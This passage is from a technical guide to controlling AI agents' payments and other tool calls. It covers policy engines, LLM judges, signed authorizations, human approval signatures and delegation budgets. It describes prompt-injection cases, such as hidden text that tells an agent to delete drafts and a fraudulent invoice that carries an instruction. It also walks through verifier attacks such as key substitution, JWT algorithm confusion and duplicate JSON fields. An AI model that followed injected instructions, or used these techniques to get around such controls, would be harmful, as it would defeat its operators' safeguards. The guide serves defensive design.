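- determinism: the same inputs give the same decision, with no language model involved in the evaluation;
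- completeness: every valid input gets a decision;
- fail-closed behavior: an invalid passport or a missing policy leads to `DENY`;
- non-bypassability: the call can't run unless the decision is `ALLOW`;
- auditability: every decision produces a signed log entry.

The algorithm checks that the passport is active, that it lists the required capability and that a policy exists for that capability. It also compares the passport's assurance level, a grade for how thoroughly someone has verified the agent's owner, with the policy's minimum. It then tests each rule and denies the call if it breaks any of them. The rules can only compare numbers and look up values in lists, so the evaluation always finishes. The reference implementation lacks the `ESCALATE` path. The guard also still depends on the framework calling the hook, and can be bypassed if the framework doesn't.

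The published algorithm doesn't take a running total as input, so it can't enforce the sample passport's daily cap. Uchibeke lists this as a limitation and plans to add rules with running totals in the next version.

In the live test described earlier, the agent under attack was a banking assistant and the forbidden actions were transfers. The policy engine made 4,437 decisions and denied 2,419 of the calls. The test had five levels with different policies, and Uchibeke compares the easiest with the hardest:

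| | Permissive policy | Restrictive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Any recipient, high limits | No capabilities, $0 limit |
| Attempts | 788 | 879 |
| Decisions by the policy engine | 586 | 1,911 |
| Calls allowed by the policy engine | 581 | 0 |
| Successful attempts | 588 (74.6%) | 0 |

Seven of the successes under the permissive policy date from a trial period before the engine was fully connected.

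Under the permissive policy, the engine stopped almost nothing. The main obstacle was the model's own refusals, since it never requested a transfer in 202 attempts. Even an engine that enforces its policy perfectly will allow the transfer if the policy is too loose. Under the restrictive policy, participants sometimes convinced the model that a transfer was legitimate and urgent, but the engine still refused it. This supports the design's central claim that persuading the model doesn't change the engine's decision.

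The zero supports little beyond that. A policy with no capabilities and a $0 limit refuses every transfer, including those of honest customers, and a faulty engine that denied everything would have produced the same result. The comparison therefore can't separate the engine's quality from the policy's strictness. A more useful test would use a policy that a bank could operate under, and count both the fraudulent transfers allowed and the honest ones refused. The participants also chose their own levels, so the two groups may have differed.

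### A language model as the judge

Google takes the opposite approach in its semantic governance policies, a feature in preview on its Gemini platform. According to Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview*, a language model evaluates each tool call that the agent's model proposes. This judge receives the user's request, the conversation so far, descriptions of the tools and the company's rules in plain English. It can only allow or deny the call, based on whether the call matches what the user wanted and complies with the rules. If either check fails, the gateway between the agent and its model replaces the call with a denial message.

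An intent check can catch actions that no one thought to forbid. Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* describes a finance agent with permission to search files, send email and delete drafts. The agent reads a planning document in which hidden text tells it to delete the drafts in a folder of forecasts. A list of permitted tools would allow the deletion, but the intent check denies it because the user never asked for it.

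The judge's verdicts are not deterministic. Deepti Sehrawat, a Google engineer quoted by Help Net Security, warns that because the verdicts come from a language model, "they may vary". Running the same request again may therefore not reproduce the verdict. Sehrawat recommends trying out policies in dry-run mode, in which the judge logs its verdicts but blocks nothing, and using the feature alongside other controls. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* shows that the log includes the judge's rationale for each verdict, which an auditor can read.

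The wording of the rules also matters more. Google Cloud's *Best practices* recommends exact figures instead of terms such as "reasonable" or "expensive". It also contains an example that AADP's treatment of the rationale would rule out. A company forbids marketing campaigns without a manager's approval. The user types that a named vice president has approved the $50,000 budget, and the judge allows the campaign because the conversation now documents an approval. Nobody in the example checks with the vice president, so a user who lied would get the same result. A fixed rule could instead require a signed approval, so that a statement about one would have no effect.

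Fixed rules work better for limiting amounts. Help Net Security's *Google's $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* (2026) describes another Google project, in which a customer with a $149 order tells an agent to refund $10,000. A gateway outside the model applies a deterministic transaction limit and blocks the refund. Google doesn't rely on a prompt instruction to enforce the limit, because prompt injection can bypass the instruction and a model update can change how the agent responds to it.

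The two approaches fail on different cases:

| Proposed action | Fixed rules and budgets | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| A $10,000 refund on a $149 order | Refuse every time, if a rule caps the amount | Should refuse if a rule states the cap, but the verdict may vary |
| A fifth $500 payment under a $2,000 daily budget | Refuse | May allow, if the earlier payments took place in other conversations |
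| Deleting drafts because of hidden text | Allow, if the agent may delete drafts | Likely to refuse, because the user did not ask for it |
| A $500 invoice from a fraudster that the user asked the agent to pay | Allow, if the supplier and amount pass | Likely to allow |

A company can require both the fixed rules and the judge to approve an action. The judge can then add refusals but can't approve anything the rules forbid, so its errors may block some legitimate work without widening the agent's permissions. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes a similar mixture in the Gemini assistant, which checks commands with both rules and a language model. The assistant also applies deterministic restrictions to outgoing links, on the grounds that no detector catches every injection.

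### Correct rules, wrong inputs

Fixed rules could also stop the deletion in Google's example if the software recorded where each instruction came from and a rule refused deletions prompted by a document. The decision would then depend on the accuracy of that record. Xu and colleagues measured how much such dependence matters in CapLease, where a separate check of authority comes before the limit on uses. This check considers the user's task, the origin of the information, the permitted scope and the organization's policy. The researchers ran 9,584 security cases through it with correct inputs, and then introduced one kind of error at a time:

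| Inputs | Unsafe executions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0 | 0% |
| Tool with a side effect marked as read-only | 9,302 | 97.1% |
| External content treated as having the user's authority | 9,020 | 94.1% |
| Organization policy left out | 141 | 1.5% |

A check that lets an agent read freely will also let it pay if the payment tool is wrongly labeled as read-only. The decision logic works as designed, but the description it relies on is false. AADP has the same weakness. When the policy classes an action as a read, AADP answers `observe`, which lets the enforcement point proceed without a permit or a report. The $500 would leave the account without being counted against the budget. Making decisions deterministic doesn't prevent this, because the same wrong label produces the same wrong answer every time.

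Similarly, if a system treats external content as the user's own, a prompt injection can pass the authority check. Hidden text in a fraudulent invoice is taken for an instruction from the company, so the check approves it. AADP guards against one version of this error. Its requests have a `source` field for who proposed the action, such as a scheduler or a language model. The sender fills in this field, so the decision point must not let it change the decision.

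The low figure of 1.5% for a missing policy suggests that few cases in the fixed set the researchers constructed depended on the organization's policy alone. It does not mean that companies can do without a policy. A company whose only protection against a $50,000 payment is its own $1,000 limit would lose that protection if the limit failed to load.

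## The signed authorization and how it is checked

Once the decision point has allowed the $500 payment, its answer may have to pass through the agent or wait before the guard acts on it. In that case the answer has to be an authorization artifact. One for this payment might read as follows, with the hashes, keys and signature shortened:

```json
{
  "type": "action-authorization/v1",
  "decision": "ALLOW",
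  "action_hash": "sha256:5e81...",
  "principal": "company:acme",
  "executor": "ed25519:a07c...",
  "audience": "guard:payments-1",
  "policy_version": "payments-42",
  "state_hash": "sha256:c3f9...",
  "nonce": "7b1e60d2...",
  "issued_at": "2026-10-07T12:00:00Z",
  "expires_at": "2026-10-07T12:01:00Z",
  "key_id": "decision-key-7",
  "signature": "m4Qx..."
}
```

The executor is the software that makes calls for the agent, and its public key identifies it. The audience is the one guard that may accept the artifact. The state hash is a fingerprint of the facts behind the decision, such as the $1,200 the agent had already spent that day. The signature covers all the other fields.

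### What each field prevents

| Field | What an attacker can do if it is missing |
|---|---|
| `type` | Present another document signed with the same key, such as a receipt |
| `decision` | Present a signed denial |
| `action_hash` | Change the amount or the account after the approval |
| `principal` | Use one company's approval to pay from a sister company's account, unless the action hash already covers the principal |
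| `executor` | Copy the artifact and use it from another machine |
| `audience` | Present copies to two guards that keep separate records, so that the supplier receives $1,000 |
| `policy_version` | Pay a supplier at 12:00:50 that the company struck off its approved list at 12:00:20 |
| `state_hash` | Pay an invoice that a bookkeeper has settled by hand since the decision |
| `nonce` | Replay the artifact, because the guard cannot tell a copy from a second approval of an identical payment |
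| `issued_at` | Exploit a guard whose clock runs slow, because nothing reveals the error |
| `expires_at` | Keep the artifact and pay next month |
| `key_id` | Nothing directly, but the guard has to try every key it holds, including keys meant for other purposes |
| `signature` | Write an artifact for any payment |

Most of these fields help only if the guard compares them with values it gets independently of the authorization. For example, it needs its own name to check the audience field and the current policy version to check the policy version field.

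OxDeAI's *Deterministic Execution Authorization Protocol*, an open-source project with a single maintainer, defines an artifact of this kind, AuthorizationV1, as a signed decision for one execution attempt. According to its documentation, an early package (version 0.5.0) bound each authorization to a hash of the proposed action (the "intent"), the policy version and a hash of the state. Each authorization also had an expiry time, which was 60 seconds after issue in the sample configuration. The documentation does not list an audience or an executor among the bindings. The sample intent contains an agent, a tool and an amount, but no recipient, so its hash would not fix who receives the money. A company that used the package for invoices would have to add the supplier's account to the intent.

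Das (2026), in *Tool Selection Is Not Execution*, an individual Internet-Draft by an independent inventor, specifies an artifact with more bindings. It includes the guard that may accept it, the permitted destination and a nonce. The draft's example artifact expires after nine seconds. Instead of a policy version, the artifact contains "epochs", counters that go up when the policy or the revocation state changes, so the guard only has to compare two numbers. In place of the arguments, it contains a hash of a record of the proposed action, and that record contains a hash of the arguments. The guard therefore checks two links, one from the artifact to the record and one from the record to the arguments it is about to send.

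### The checks in order

Suppose the guard receives the artifact together with a request to pay. It would go through these steps and refuse the payment at the first failure:

1. Parse the artifact strictly. Refuse duplicate names, missing or unknown fields and values of the wrong type.
2. Use `key_id` to look up a pinned key, which is a public key that an administrator installed on the guard in advance.
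3. Check the signature with that key and with the one algorithm configured for it.
4. Check that `type` is the expected type and that `decision` is exactly `ALLOW`.
5. Compare `audience` with the guard's own name, and make the executor prove that it holds the private key matching `executor`.
6. Compare the issue and expiry times with the clock, and refuse any lifetime longer than the guard's own maximum.
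7. Compare the policy version and the relevant state with their current values.
8. Build the action object from the exact call about to go out, hash it and compare the result with `action_hash`.
9. Check that nobody has revoked the key or the artifact.
10. Consume the artifact, which means recording it as used in one indivisible step that fails if the record already contains it.
11. Execute the call from step 8.

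Steps 4 to 8 only compare values, so a guard can reorder them without changing which payments it allows. Das's pseudocode uses a different order, hashing the live arguments first and comparing the epochs after checking for earlier use. Das does require that the line of code that calls the tool be unreachable when any check fails, so a guard that logs a denial and then makes the call anyway doesn't conform.

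The guard must check the signature before it relies on any field in the authorization, because until then an attacker may have written all of it. If the guard looked up revocation records or budgets first, anyone could make it query those systems by sending it arbitrary text.

The guard must mark the artifact as used only after all the comparisons. If it did so in step 4, an attacker could present a copy of the artifact with a request for $5,000. The guard would refuse that request in step 8, but the genuine $500 payment would then fail too, because its artifact would already count as used.

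The guard also has to record the artifact as used before it executes the action. If it paid first and crashed before recording the use, the artifact would still look unused after a restart, and the guard could pay the supplier again. If it records the use first, a crash can leave an invoice unpaid, which is usually less harmful than paying twice.

The artifact can expire after the time check succeeds but before the payment goes out. If the check succeeds at 12:00:50 and the revocation lookup then takes 20 seconds, the payment goes out ten seconds after the artifact has expired. The guard should therefore check the time again just before step 10.

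*bounded_authority_protocol* (2026), an open format for signed grants with a verifier written in Elixir, separates the comparisons from the steps that need stored records. Its verifier takes the trusted key, the expected audience, the arguments and the time as explicit inputs. If verification succeeds, it returns "facts", which the documentation stresses do not authorize anything. A separate service handles live revocation and records which grants have been used. This design makes it harder for a programmer to mistake a valid signature for permission to act.

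A verifier with no hidden inputs is also easy to test. The Elixir verifier, a separate checking program, and versions in TypeScript, Python and Rust all pass the project's 283 published test cases. This is good evidence that the implementations read the format the same way. However, they all come from one project, so they could all share a flaw in the design.

### Shared secrets and public-key signatures

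The early OxDeAI package authenticated its authorizations with HMAC, the standard way to build a message authentication code from a hash function. The policy engine computed the code with a secret from its configuration. A guard needed the same secret to check an authorization, so it could also forge one.

How much this matters depends on where the guard runs. The early package is a library, which a developer can load into the same program that makes the paid calls. An intruder who controls that program can make the calls directly, so they gain little by forging an authorization. HMAC is a reasonable choice in that setup, since it is fast and needs no key pairs.

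A shared secret is a much larger risk when the guards run on separate machines. Someone who finds the secret in a guard's backup or configuration file can forge authorizations without taking over a guard. The company could give each guard its own secret, so a leak at one guard doesn't affect the others. But the decision point would then have to store a secret for every guard, and a leaked secret would still work at the guard it came from.

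The two methods also differ as evidence. If a payment is disputed, an auditor can't tell from an HMAC whether the decision point or the guard produced it, because both had the secret. A public-key signature points to the holder of the private key. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026), a conceptual preprint from IBM France, adds a further separation, in which one layer evaluates policy and another issues the authorization.

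OxDeAI may have moved to public-key signatures, but its current overview doesn't confirm this. The overview includes a signed list of revoked keys among the protocol's artifacts and custody of the signing key among the remaining risks, both of which are consistent with such a move. But it doesn't name the algorithm, and the word "signed" doesn't identify it, because OxDeAI also called its HMAC authorizations signed. A company should confirm the scheme in the specifications before it gives verification keys to its guards.

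### Attacks on the verifier

A sound signature scheme doesn't help if an attacker can choose how the guard applies it. For example, an attacker could generate a new key pair, sign an authorization for $5,000 and include the matching public key in the artifact. The signature is valid for that key, so a guard that uses the enclosed key will accept it. The same attack works if the guard downloads the key from a web address in the artifact. Pinned keys prevent this, as long as the guard uses `key_id` only to choose among them. *bounded_authority_protocol* has a function that extracts the key identifier before verification and labels the result `trust: :not_evaluated`.

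The choice of algorithm is open to the same abuse. The JSON Web Token (JWT), a widely used format for signed tokens, names its algorithm in a header that the presenter supplies. Some early JWT libraries accepted unsigned tokens if the header gave the algorithm as `none`. Others used a public key as an HMAC secret if the header specified HMAC. An attacker changed the header and computed an HMAC with the public key, which anyone can obtain, and the library then did the same computation and found a match. A system that moves from HMAC to signatures is exposed to this attack if its guards accept both methods during the transition. The guard should therefore store the permitted algorithm next to each key and ignore the one named in the artifact.

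Duplicate names in JSON, which can make two programs read different payments from one request, can also defeat a signature check. Suppose the signature covers the canonical form of the artifact, and the attacker adds a second audience to a genuine one:

```text
"audience":"guard:payments-2", ... "audience":"guard:payments-1"
```

The library that checks the signature keeps the last value, so it reconstructs the original artifact and the signature verifies. If other code in the second guard reads the raw text again and keeps the first value, it reads the second guard's name and accepts an artifact meant for the first guard. *bounded_authority_protocol* rejects duplicates at every level of nesting. It's also safer for the guard to parse the artifact once and pass the same parsed object to every later check.

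Another attack uses a genuine document for the wrong purpose. In some designs, including the Open Agent Passport, the decision point signs a log entry for every decision, including denials. An agent could request a $5,000 payment, receive a signed denial that describes that exact payment, and present it to the guard. The signature and the hash would both be correct, so only the check in step 4 would stop the payment. OxDeAI has separate signed formats for authorizations, delegations and lists of revoked keys, and a guard has to tell them apart. *SPEC Mandate v1*, a format for signed permissions, includes a payload type that states the document's kind and version. This label protects against the attack only if the signature covers it. Using different keys for permissions and log entries adds further protection.

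The audience check can fail if the audience name is too broad. If every guard in the company uses the name "payments", an artifact issued for the test system will also work on the live one. Das also considers an attacker who replaces an approved tool server with one that offers a tool with the same name. The artifact therefore has to identify both the guard and the destination. The guard has to read its own name from its configuration, not from the request, because the presenter controls the request.

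### Stolen artifacts and proof of possession

A bearer artifact works for anyone who holds it. A thief who copies the artifact for the $500 payment gains much less than one who copies an API key, because the thief can only pay the right supplier the right amount within the minute. Theft is more serious when the action returns something, such as a download of customer records, because the records go to whoever presents the artifact.

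The remedy is to tie the artifact to a key that the thief doesn't have. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) standardized this for OAuth tokens. The server that issues a token binds it to the client's public key. With each request, the client sends a proof signed with the matching private key, as a JWT in a request header (Spring, *OAuth 2.0 DPoP-bound Access Tokens*). The service checks that the proof's key matches the one bound to the token, so a copied token is useless without the private key. The proof also states the request's method and address, the time and a unique identifier. A captured proof therefore can't be used at another address, and a service that keeps the identifiers can recognize a repeat.

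DPoP doesn't protect the body of the request, which normally contains the amount and the account. An exact-action design already protects these with the action hash. *bounded_authority_protocol* combines the two by requiring a DPoP proof from the holder and checking it together with a digest of the request.

An agent's private key has to stay in the surrounding software, where the model can't read it. Otherwise a prompt injection could make the model reveal the key along with the artifact. Even if the key is hidden, an attacker who manipulates the agent can get the software to sign proofs for the agent's own requests. Proof of possession stops outsiders who copy an artifact, but the remaining checks have to deal with a manipulated agent.

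AADP's unsigned permit also works for anyone who holds it, so Saha recommends binding it to the key of the guard that requested it. So far, onedoor only reserves the error code `sender_mismatch` for this check and never returns it.

### Changes between check and use

Security engineers call a flaw "time of check to time of use" when something changes after a program checks it but before the program relies on the result. Between the check and the payment, either the payment's arguments or the conditions around it can change.

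The arguments can change inside the guard's own program after the check. For example, the guard may hash a payment object in memory and find that it matches, but another part of the program with a reference to that object could replace the account number before the request goes out. A later component that adds defaults or rewrites addresses can accidentally cause a similar problem. The guard can prevent this by producing the final request once, deriving the action object from those bytes and sending the same bytes. Das puts the check in the component that invokes the tool for this reason. Goujon states that the model's guarantee assumes the executed action is identical to the verified one, the keys are intact and every path has a correct guard. Deriving the hash from the outgoing bytes is one way to satisfy the first assumption.

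Changes in the world are harder to rule out. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe a pipeline that posts students' grades. The program takes a snapshot of the current data and prepares the exact changes. A person approves the hash of those changes, and the program verifies that nothing has changed before it writes anything. In the invoice example, the guard would check that the invoice is still open and the supplier still approved.

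The state hash could do this job, but only if it covers the right facts. In the early OxDeAI package, the state includes budgets, rate counters and recent nonces for each agent, which all change constantly. If the guard required the hash of the whole state to still match, a $20 purchase by another agent would invalidate the approval of the $500 invoice. If the guard didn't compare the hash at all, an auditor could still use it to confirm which state the decision was based on, but it wouldn't stop any payments. Hashing only the facts that matter to a payment avoids both problems, but someone then has to identify those facts for every type of action.

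Saha points out that the budget does not need to be checked again because the decision point has already reserved the $500. A deadline limits how much everything else can change.

Some gap always remains, because a bookkeeper could settle the invoice just after the guard's last check. Only the system that holds the invoice can close this gap, by checking the status and making the payment in one indivisible step. If the payment service accepts an instruction such as "pay invoice 1093 only if it is still open", the guard should use it.

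### What OxDeAI leaves to its users

Most of the residual risks in OxDeAI's published list concern things that a verifier must trust. Anyone who obtains the signing key can issue any authorization, and anyone who supplies false state can get a valid approval for a payment that should have failed. An attacker who can edit the guard's configuration can add a pinned key or change the guard's name, after which every check succeeds as designed. The list also includes the durability of the record of used authorizations and the placement of the guard.

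Clock synchronization is also on the list because a slow clock keeps artifacts usable for too long. If the guard's clock runs five minutes slow, an artifact issued at 12:00 with a one-minute lifetime stays usable until 12:06, when the guard's clock reads 12:01. The `issued_at` field helps expose the fault. A fresh artifact appears to come from five minutes in the future, so a guard that refuses such artifacts will reject normal payments and someone will investigate. This check does not stop an attacker who holds an artifact back for five minutes and uses it in the sixth.

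The last item on the list is that no independent security review of OxDeAI is complete. The project advises against relying on it for critical production systems without review, integration testing and hardening. Its specifications are unfinished, and the maintainer doesn't consider its draft white paper ready for publication. The reference implementation is in TypeScript, and test programs in Go and Python check conformance. OxDeAI is a useful example of how the parts of such a system work together, but there is little outside evidence that its code resists the attacks above.

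### A signed artifact or a direct answer

Each field and check described so far is another thing a programmer can get wrong. A guard can avoid most of them by querying the decision point directly and acting immediately on a plain yes or no. The OpenID Foundation's *Authorization API* (2025) standardizes this exchange. The guard then needs no pinned signing keys, artifact parser or proof of possession. The answer also reflects the current policy and budget, so there is no old approval to revoke.

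The security of a direct answer depends on the connection. According to Saha, an attacker on an unprotected connection could rewrite the request before the decision, change a denial into a permit on the way back, or capture a permit and use it. AADP therefore requires encryption, protection against alteration and proof of identity from both sides. Delay is rarely a problem when the two components are close together. In onedoor, a full cycle of decision and report takes about 0.49 milliseconds on one machine, though Saha gives this figure only as an order of magnitude.

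A secure connection protects the decision point's answer only between the connection's two endpoints. Saha identifies two situations in which this isn't enough. In one, a gateway between the guard and the decision point decrypts the traffic and could alter the answer. In the other, someone has to store the permit, forward it or use it in another organization. Both situations require a signed permit that contains a hash of the action, an expiry time and the identity of the guard. Saha warns implementers not to assume that AADP's current permit offers this protection.

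A signature is also useful if the guard can't reach the decision point when the payment is due, or if an outside auditor needs to verify the approval later. However, if two guards may accept the same artifact, they need a network connection to consult a shared record of used artifacts. A guard can work offline only if the artifact names it as the sole guard and it keeps its own record, and even then it may miss a recent revocation.

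A company that runs its own decision point next to its own payment guard is better off starting with a direct answer over a secure connection, which has fewer parts and no stale approvals. A signed artifact is worth the added complexity once the approval has to pass through the agent or a gateway, or someone outside the company needs proof of it.

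## Human approval and delegation

A manager's approval of a payment usually reaches the guard through an app that someone else may run, and an auditor may want proof of the approval a year later. In many companies, the approval is a click that a workflow tool stores in its own database, where whoever runs the tool could add or change it. Schrock's *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (latest revision August 2026) replaces the click with a signature from a key that the manager holds. Schrock intends the draft for the IETF's standards track, but it is still an individual submission.

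### A manager's signature on one payment

Suppose the supplier on the $500 invoice has changed its bank account. In that case the company's policy requires approval from two of three managers: the controller, the treasurer and the head of purchasing. The decision point answers "escalate", and an approval service prepares an authorization context for each manager. The controller's might contain these fields, among others:

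```json
{
  "action_hash": "sha256:5e81...",
  "policy_hash": "sha256:77ab...",
  "initiator": "agent:invoices",
  "authorization_instance": "Q0ND...",
  "audience": "https://payments.acme.example",
  "approver": "controller",
  "required_approvals": 2,
  "nonce": "R9w1...",
  "issued_at": "2026-10-07T12:00:00Z",
  "expires_at": "2026-10-07T12:15:00Z"
}
```

The action hash, audience, nonce and expiry work as they do in an authorization artifact. The window is 15 minutes, as in the draft's example, because a person needs longer than a guard to check a payment. The policy hash identifies the exact text of the policy, so a signature given under one version isn't valid under the next, even if the policy keeps its name.

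The manager signs in four steps:

1. The signing app builds a readable description of the payment from the action object and displays it.
2. The app puts the context into canonical form and hashes it.
3. It passes the hash as a challenge to the authenticator, a chip in the manager's phone or a separate security key, using WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys.
4. The authenticator asks for a fingerprint or PIN and returns a signature that covers the challenge.

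A manager who refuses signs the refusal in the same way. Schrock also permits keys held in ordinary software, which give less assurance. An agent that runs on the controller's laptop might be able to use such a key, but it can't supply a fingerprint. If the approval service holds the managers' keys, the signature shows only what the service's operator claims.

### Why an approval is not yet an authorization

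Even with two signatures, the payment still needs authorization from the decision point. In Schrock's words, "A receipt is evidence, not authorization." The approval service puts the action object, the contexts and the signatures into a bundle and sends it to the decision point, which verifies it. A bundle that passes every check gets the result `SATISFIED`, which means only that the approval requirement is met. The decision point then evaluates the current policy again and, if that also passes, issues the authorization artifact that the guard accepts.

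Both managers might sign by 12:05, but other payments might use up the day's budget by 12:10. A decision point that treats the signatures as evidence will still refuse the payment. If the signatures were the authorization, anyone who collected two could bypass the budget and every other rule.

A satisfied bundle can also serve as the signed approval that was missing from Google's marketing example. Schrock requires the decision point to tie each bundle to a single grant so that one bundle cannot yield two artifacts. After the payment, the signed contexts go into a receipt that also records the use of the authorization. An auditor can verify the receipt offline.

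### Self-approval, combined signatures and false enrollment

The approval procedure would be pointless if an agent could approve its own proposal. Separation of duties is the old accounting rule that whoever requests a payment may not also approve it. Schrock applies it by requiring that the initiator not be an approver and that all approvers be different. The decision point must also use its own policy to determine who may approve. If it accepted the list of approvers in the bundle, an attacker could name three accomplices and supply valid signatures from two of them.

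The rule compares identifiers, so it has limits that Schrock acknowledges. Two managers can collude, someone can coerce a manager, and one person with two enrolled identities can count as two approvers. In these cases, the signatures show which identities approved the payment, which may deter insiders but doesn't stop them.

A subtler attack combines genuine signatures from separate attempts. At 12:00 the approval service asks the three managers to approve the $500 payment. The controller signs, but the head of purchasing refuses because she has phoned the supplier, who knows nothing about a new account. Her refusal ends the attempt. At 12:05 an attacker who controls the approval service submits the identical action object again. This time the treasurer signs, but the controller, who has since heard about the call, refuses. The attacker combines the controller's signature from 12:00 with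 the treasurer's from 12:05. Both are genuine and unexpired, and they cover the same payment under the same policy, although neither attempt had two approvals.

The `authorization_instance` field prevents this. For each attempt, the decision point or another component it trusts creates and records a random value of at least 128 bits. Every context in the attempt contains that attempt's value, so the two signatures in the example cover different values and the decision point refuses the bundle. The approval service must not choose the value, because a dishonest service could use the same one at 12:00 and 12:05. The decision point therefore checks the value in the contexts against the recorded one. An identifier on the outside of the bundle would not help, because no manager signs it.

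Verifiers look up each manager's public key in a directory. If the operator of the approval service controls that directory, the operator can impersonate a manager without the manager's private key, by creating a new key pair, enrolling the public key under the manager's name and signing with the new private key. Schrock requires the company to sign the directory with its own key. If the company leaves the directory to the operator, one of the company's administrators or a group of already enrolled approvers must countersign every new entry. If neither control is in place, a verifier must treat every approval as the operator's own assertion, even if the keys are kept in secure hardware. The reference implementation doesn't yet do this, so a company that relies on it has to check who controls the directory.

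### When the screen shows a different payment

Suppose the controller's phone displays "$500 to DE-4471", but the context it passes to the authenticator contains the hash of a $5,000 payment to DE-9902. She reads the screen, touches the sensor and produces a valid signature for the wrong payment. The action hash, nonce, expiry and audience are all correct for the $5,000 payment, so the decision point accepts the signature. Schrock calls this presentation attack the gravest risk in the protocol.

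More cryptography doesn't prove what the manager saw. A signature links a key to a string of bytes, and those bytes don't include what appeared on the screen. The app could add a hash of the displayed text, and the draft has an optional field for one, `display_hash`. But an app that shows false payment details can also report a hash of text it never displayed. The field is useful when the verifier has a separate reason to trust the app. Even then, it doesn't prove that the text reached the screen or that the manager understood it.

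Schrock instead requires controls on how the signing app shows the payment to the manager. The app must build its description from the exact bytes that it hashes. If a dishonest approval service sends a $5,000 action object with a description reading "$500", the app ignores that description and shows $5,000. For high-value payments, the policy must also include the display template, so that the policy hash covers it. Otherwise someone could alter the template to leave out the account number. Neither control helps if the app itself is malicious.

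For the largest payments, the amount and the account must also appear on a second display that the operator of the approval service doesn't control. The payment service might take these details from the request it received and send them to the manager over a separate channel. An attacker then has to falsify both displays, or hope that the manager doesn't compare them. A separate device gives more protection than a second message to the same phone, since malware on that phone could alter both displays. Schrock concedes that without a trusted display, accurate rendering depends on these controls, audits and drills rather than on mathematics.

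The agent can also mislead the manager even when the display is accurate. Schrock lets the agent attach a reason for asking, such as the size of the payment, and up to 280 characters of text. An agent under prompt injection might write that the treasurer has already confirmed the new account. The app must therefore show the text without links or formatting and label it as an unverified claim. All managers must receive the same reason, because a dishonest approval service could otherwise send each of them a different one.

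None of this helps if managers approve without reading. Schrock restricts the procedure to rare, high-risk actions and recommends fixed limits for routine ones. He also suggests tracking how quickly people sign and how often they refuse. To test whether managers read what they sign, the drills sometimes show those who have agreed to take part a display that doesn't match the payment.

### Delegation that can only narrow

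When people approve only a few actions, agents handle the routine work and may delegate part of it to other agents. For example, the invoice agent, authorized to spend $1,000, might ask a purchasing agent to buy printer paper for up to $300. The purchasing agent's authorization (the child) must not allow anything that the invoice agent's authorization (the parent) doesn't. According to *Agent Delegation Profile* (2026), another Internet-Draft, existing OAuth mechanisms alone don't guarantee this along a whole chain of delegations. Its example is a rental service that receives a request from an agent whose operator has no relationship with the customer. The service needs to verify that the customer granted the authority and that nobody along the chain expanded it.

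Birgisson, Politz, Erlingsson and colleagues gave an influential solution in 2014 with macaroons, which are tokens that any holder can restrict without contacting the issuer. The issuing service starts with a secret key *k* and an identifier, and computes a message authentication code. Each holder who adds a restriction uses the previous code as the key for the next one:

*t*₀ = MAC(*k*, identifier)

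*t*₁ = MAC(*t*₀, "at most $300 per payment")

*t*₂ = MAC(*t*₁, "office supplies only")

The invoice agent holds *t*₀, adds both restrictions and gives the purchasing agent the identifier, the two restrictions and *t*₂. The service, which knows *k*, recomputes the chain, compares the result with *t*₂ and checks that the payment meets both restrictions. The purchasing agent can add a third restriction, but it can't remove "office supplies only" because that requires *t*₁, which it can't compute from *t*₂. Because *k* is a shared secret, any service that can use it to verify macaroons can also create unrestricted ones.

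OxDeAI's DelegationV1 uses public-key signatures for the same purpose. In the project's example, a parent authorization has a budget of 1,000 and the delegation sets a maximum of 300. The child presents the chain, and the guard verifies it locally with Ed25519. Delegation stops after one step, so the purchasing agent couldn't pass its authority to a third agent. This limit rules out some useful arrangements but keeps verification simple.

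In a delegation chain with several steps, each step can pass a comparison with the one before it while the whole chain widens the authority. *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) gives the example of a rule that accepts B as no broader than A and C as no broader than B, but doesn't accept C under A. Checking one step at a time would let a grandchild do C even though the original authorization didn't cover it. Schrock's design therefore rejects chains of several steps unless the comparison rule is transitive, meaning that whenever it accepts B under A and C under B, it also accepts C under A. Comparing lists of exact actions is transitive, because a subset of a subset is still a subset. A child must also expire no later than its parent and use the same currency.

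People, too, can delegate only the authority they have. If a manager who may approve up to $10,000 gives a deputy authority to approve up to $20,000, the deputy may still approve only up to $10,000. In his draft on approvals, Schrock defines a deputy's authority as the overlap between the delegation and the manager's own authority at the time of signing, though the reference implementation doesn't yet check this.

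A user may also want protection from the company that operates the agent. In *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026), the user signs a receipt before the agent starts. The receipt lists allowed and denied operations, a time window and prohibitions that the operator can't override. It also contains a hash of the operator's instructions, so later changes to them can be detected. When one agent assigns work to another, it creates a sub-receipt that identifies the parent receipt, and a verifier checks that the sub-receipt's scope falls within the parent's. The assigning agent signs the two receipt identifiers together, so an attacker can't attach the sub-receipt to a parent with broader permissions. If an agent needs to take one action outside its scope, it must get a separate "micro-receipt" from the user.

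### Why the parent's budget has to shrink

Narrowing alone doesn't protect a budget. The purchasing agent's $300 is less than the invoice agent's $1,000, so the delegation passes the comparison. But if the parent keeps its full budget, the two agents can spend $1,300 between them. If the invoice agent creates three children with $400 each, every child is narrower than the parent, and the four agents together can spend $2,200. In general, a parent with budget *B* and children with limits *c*₁ to *c*ₙ can lead to total spending of

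*B* + *c*₁ + ... + *c*ₙ

even though the company authorized only *B*. The comparison misses this because it looks at one child and its parent, never at the other children.

The remedy is to take the child's money out of the parent's budget when the child is created:

| Event | Parent can still spend | Child can still spend | Spent so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company authorizes the parent | $1,000 | – | $0 |
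| The parent creates a child with $300 | $700 | $300 | $0 |
| The parent pays $600 | $100 | $300 | $600 |
| The child pays $250 | $100 | $50 | $850 |
| The parent tries to create another child with $200 | Refused, $100 left | $50 | $850 |

The last three columns always add up to $1,000. Schrock describes this as delegation that "transfers rather than copies authority". The software reserves $300 from the parent, records the amount as spent on this child and only then registers the child. If it crashes after the deduction, the $300 can't be used until someone corrects the records. If it registered the child first, a crash could leave the child with $300 and the parent with its full $1,000.

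Checking the balance and reserving the money must be one indivisible step, as with the daily budget. Schrock requires implementers to test this with concurrent requests for at least three children whose limits are each valid alone but too large in total.

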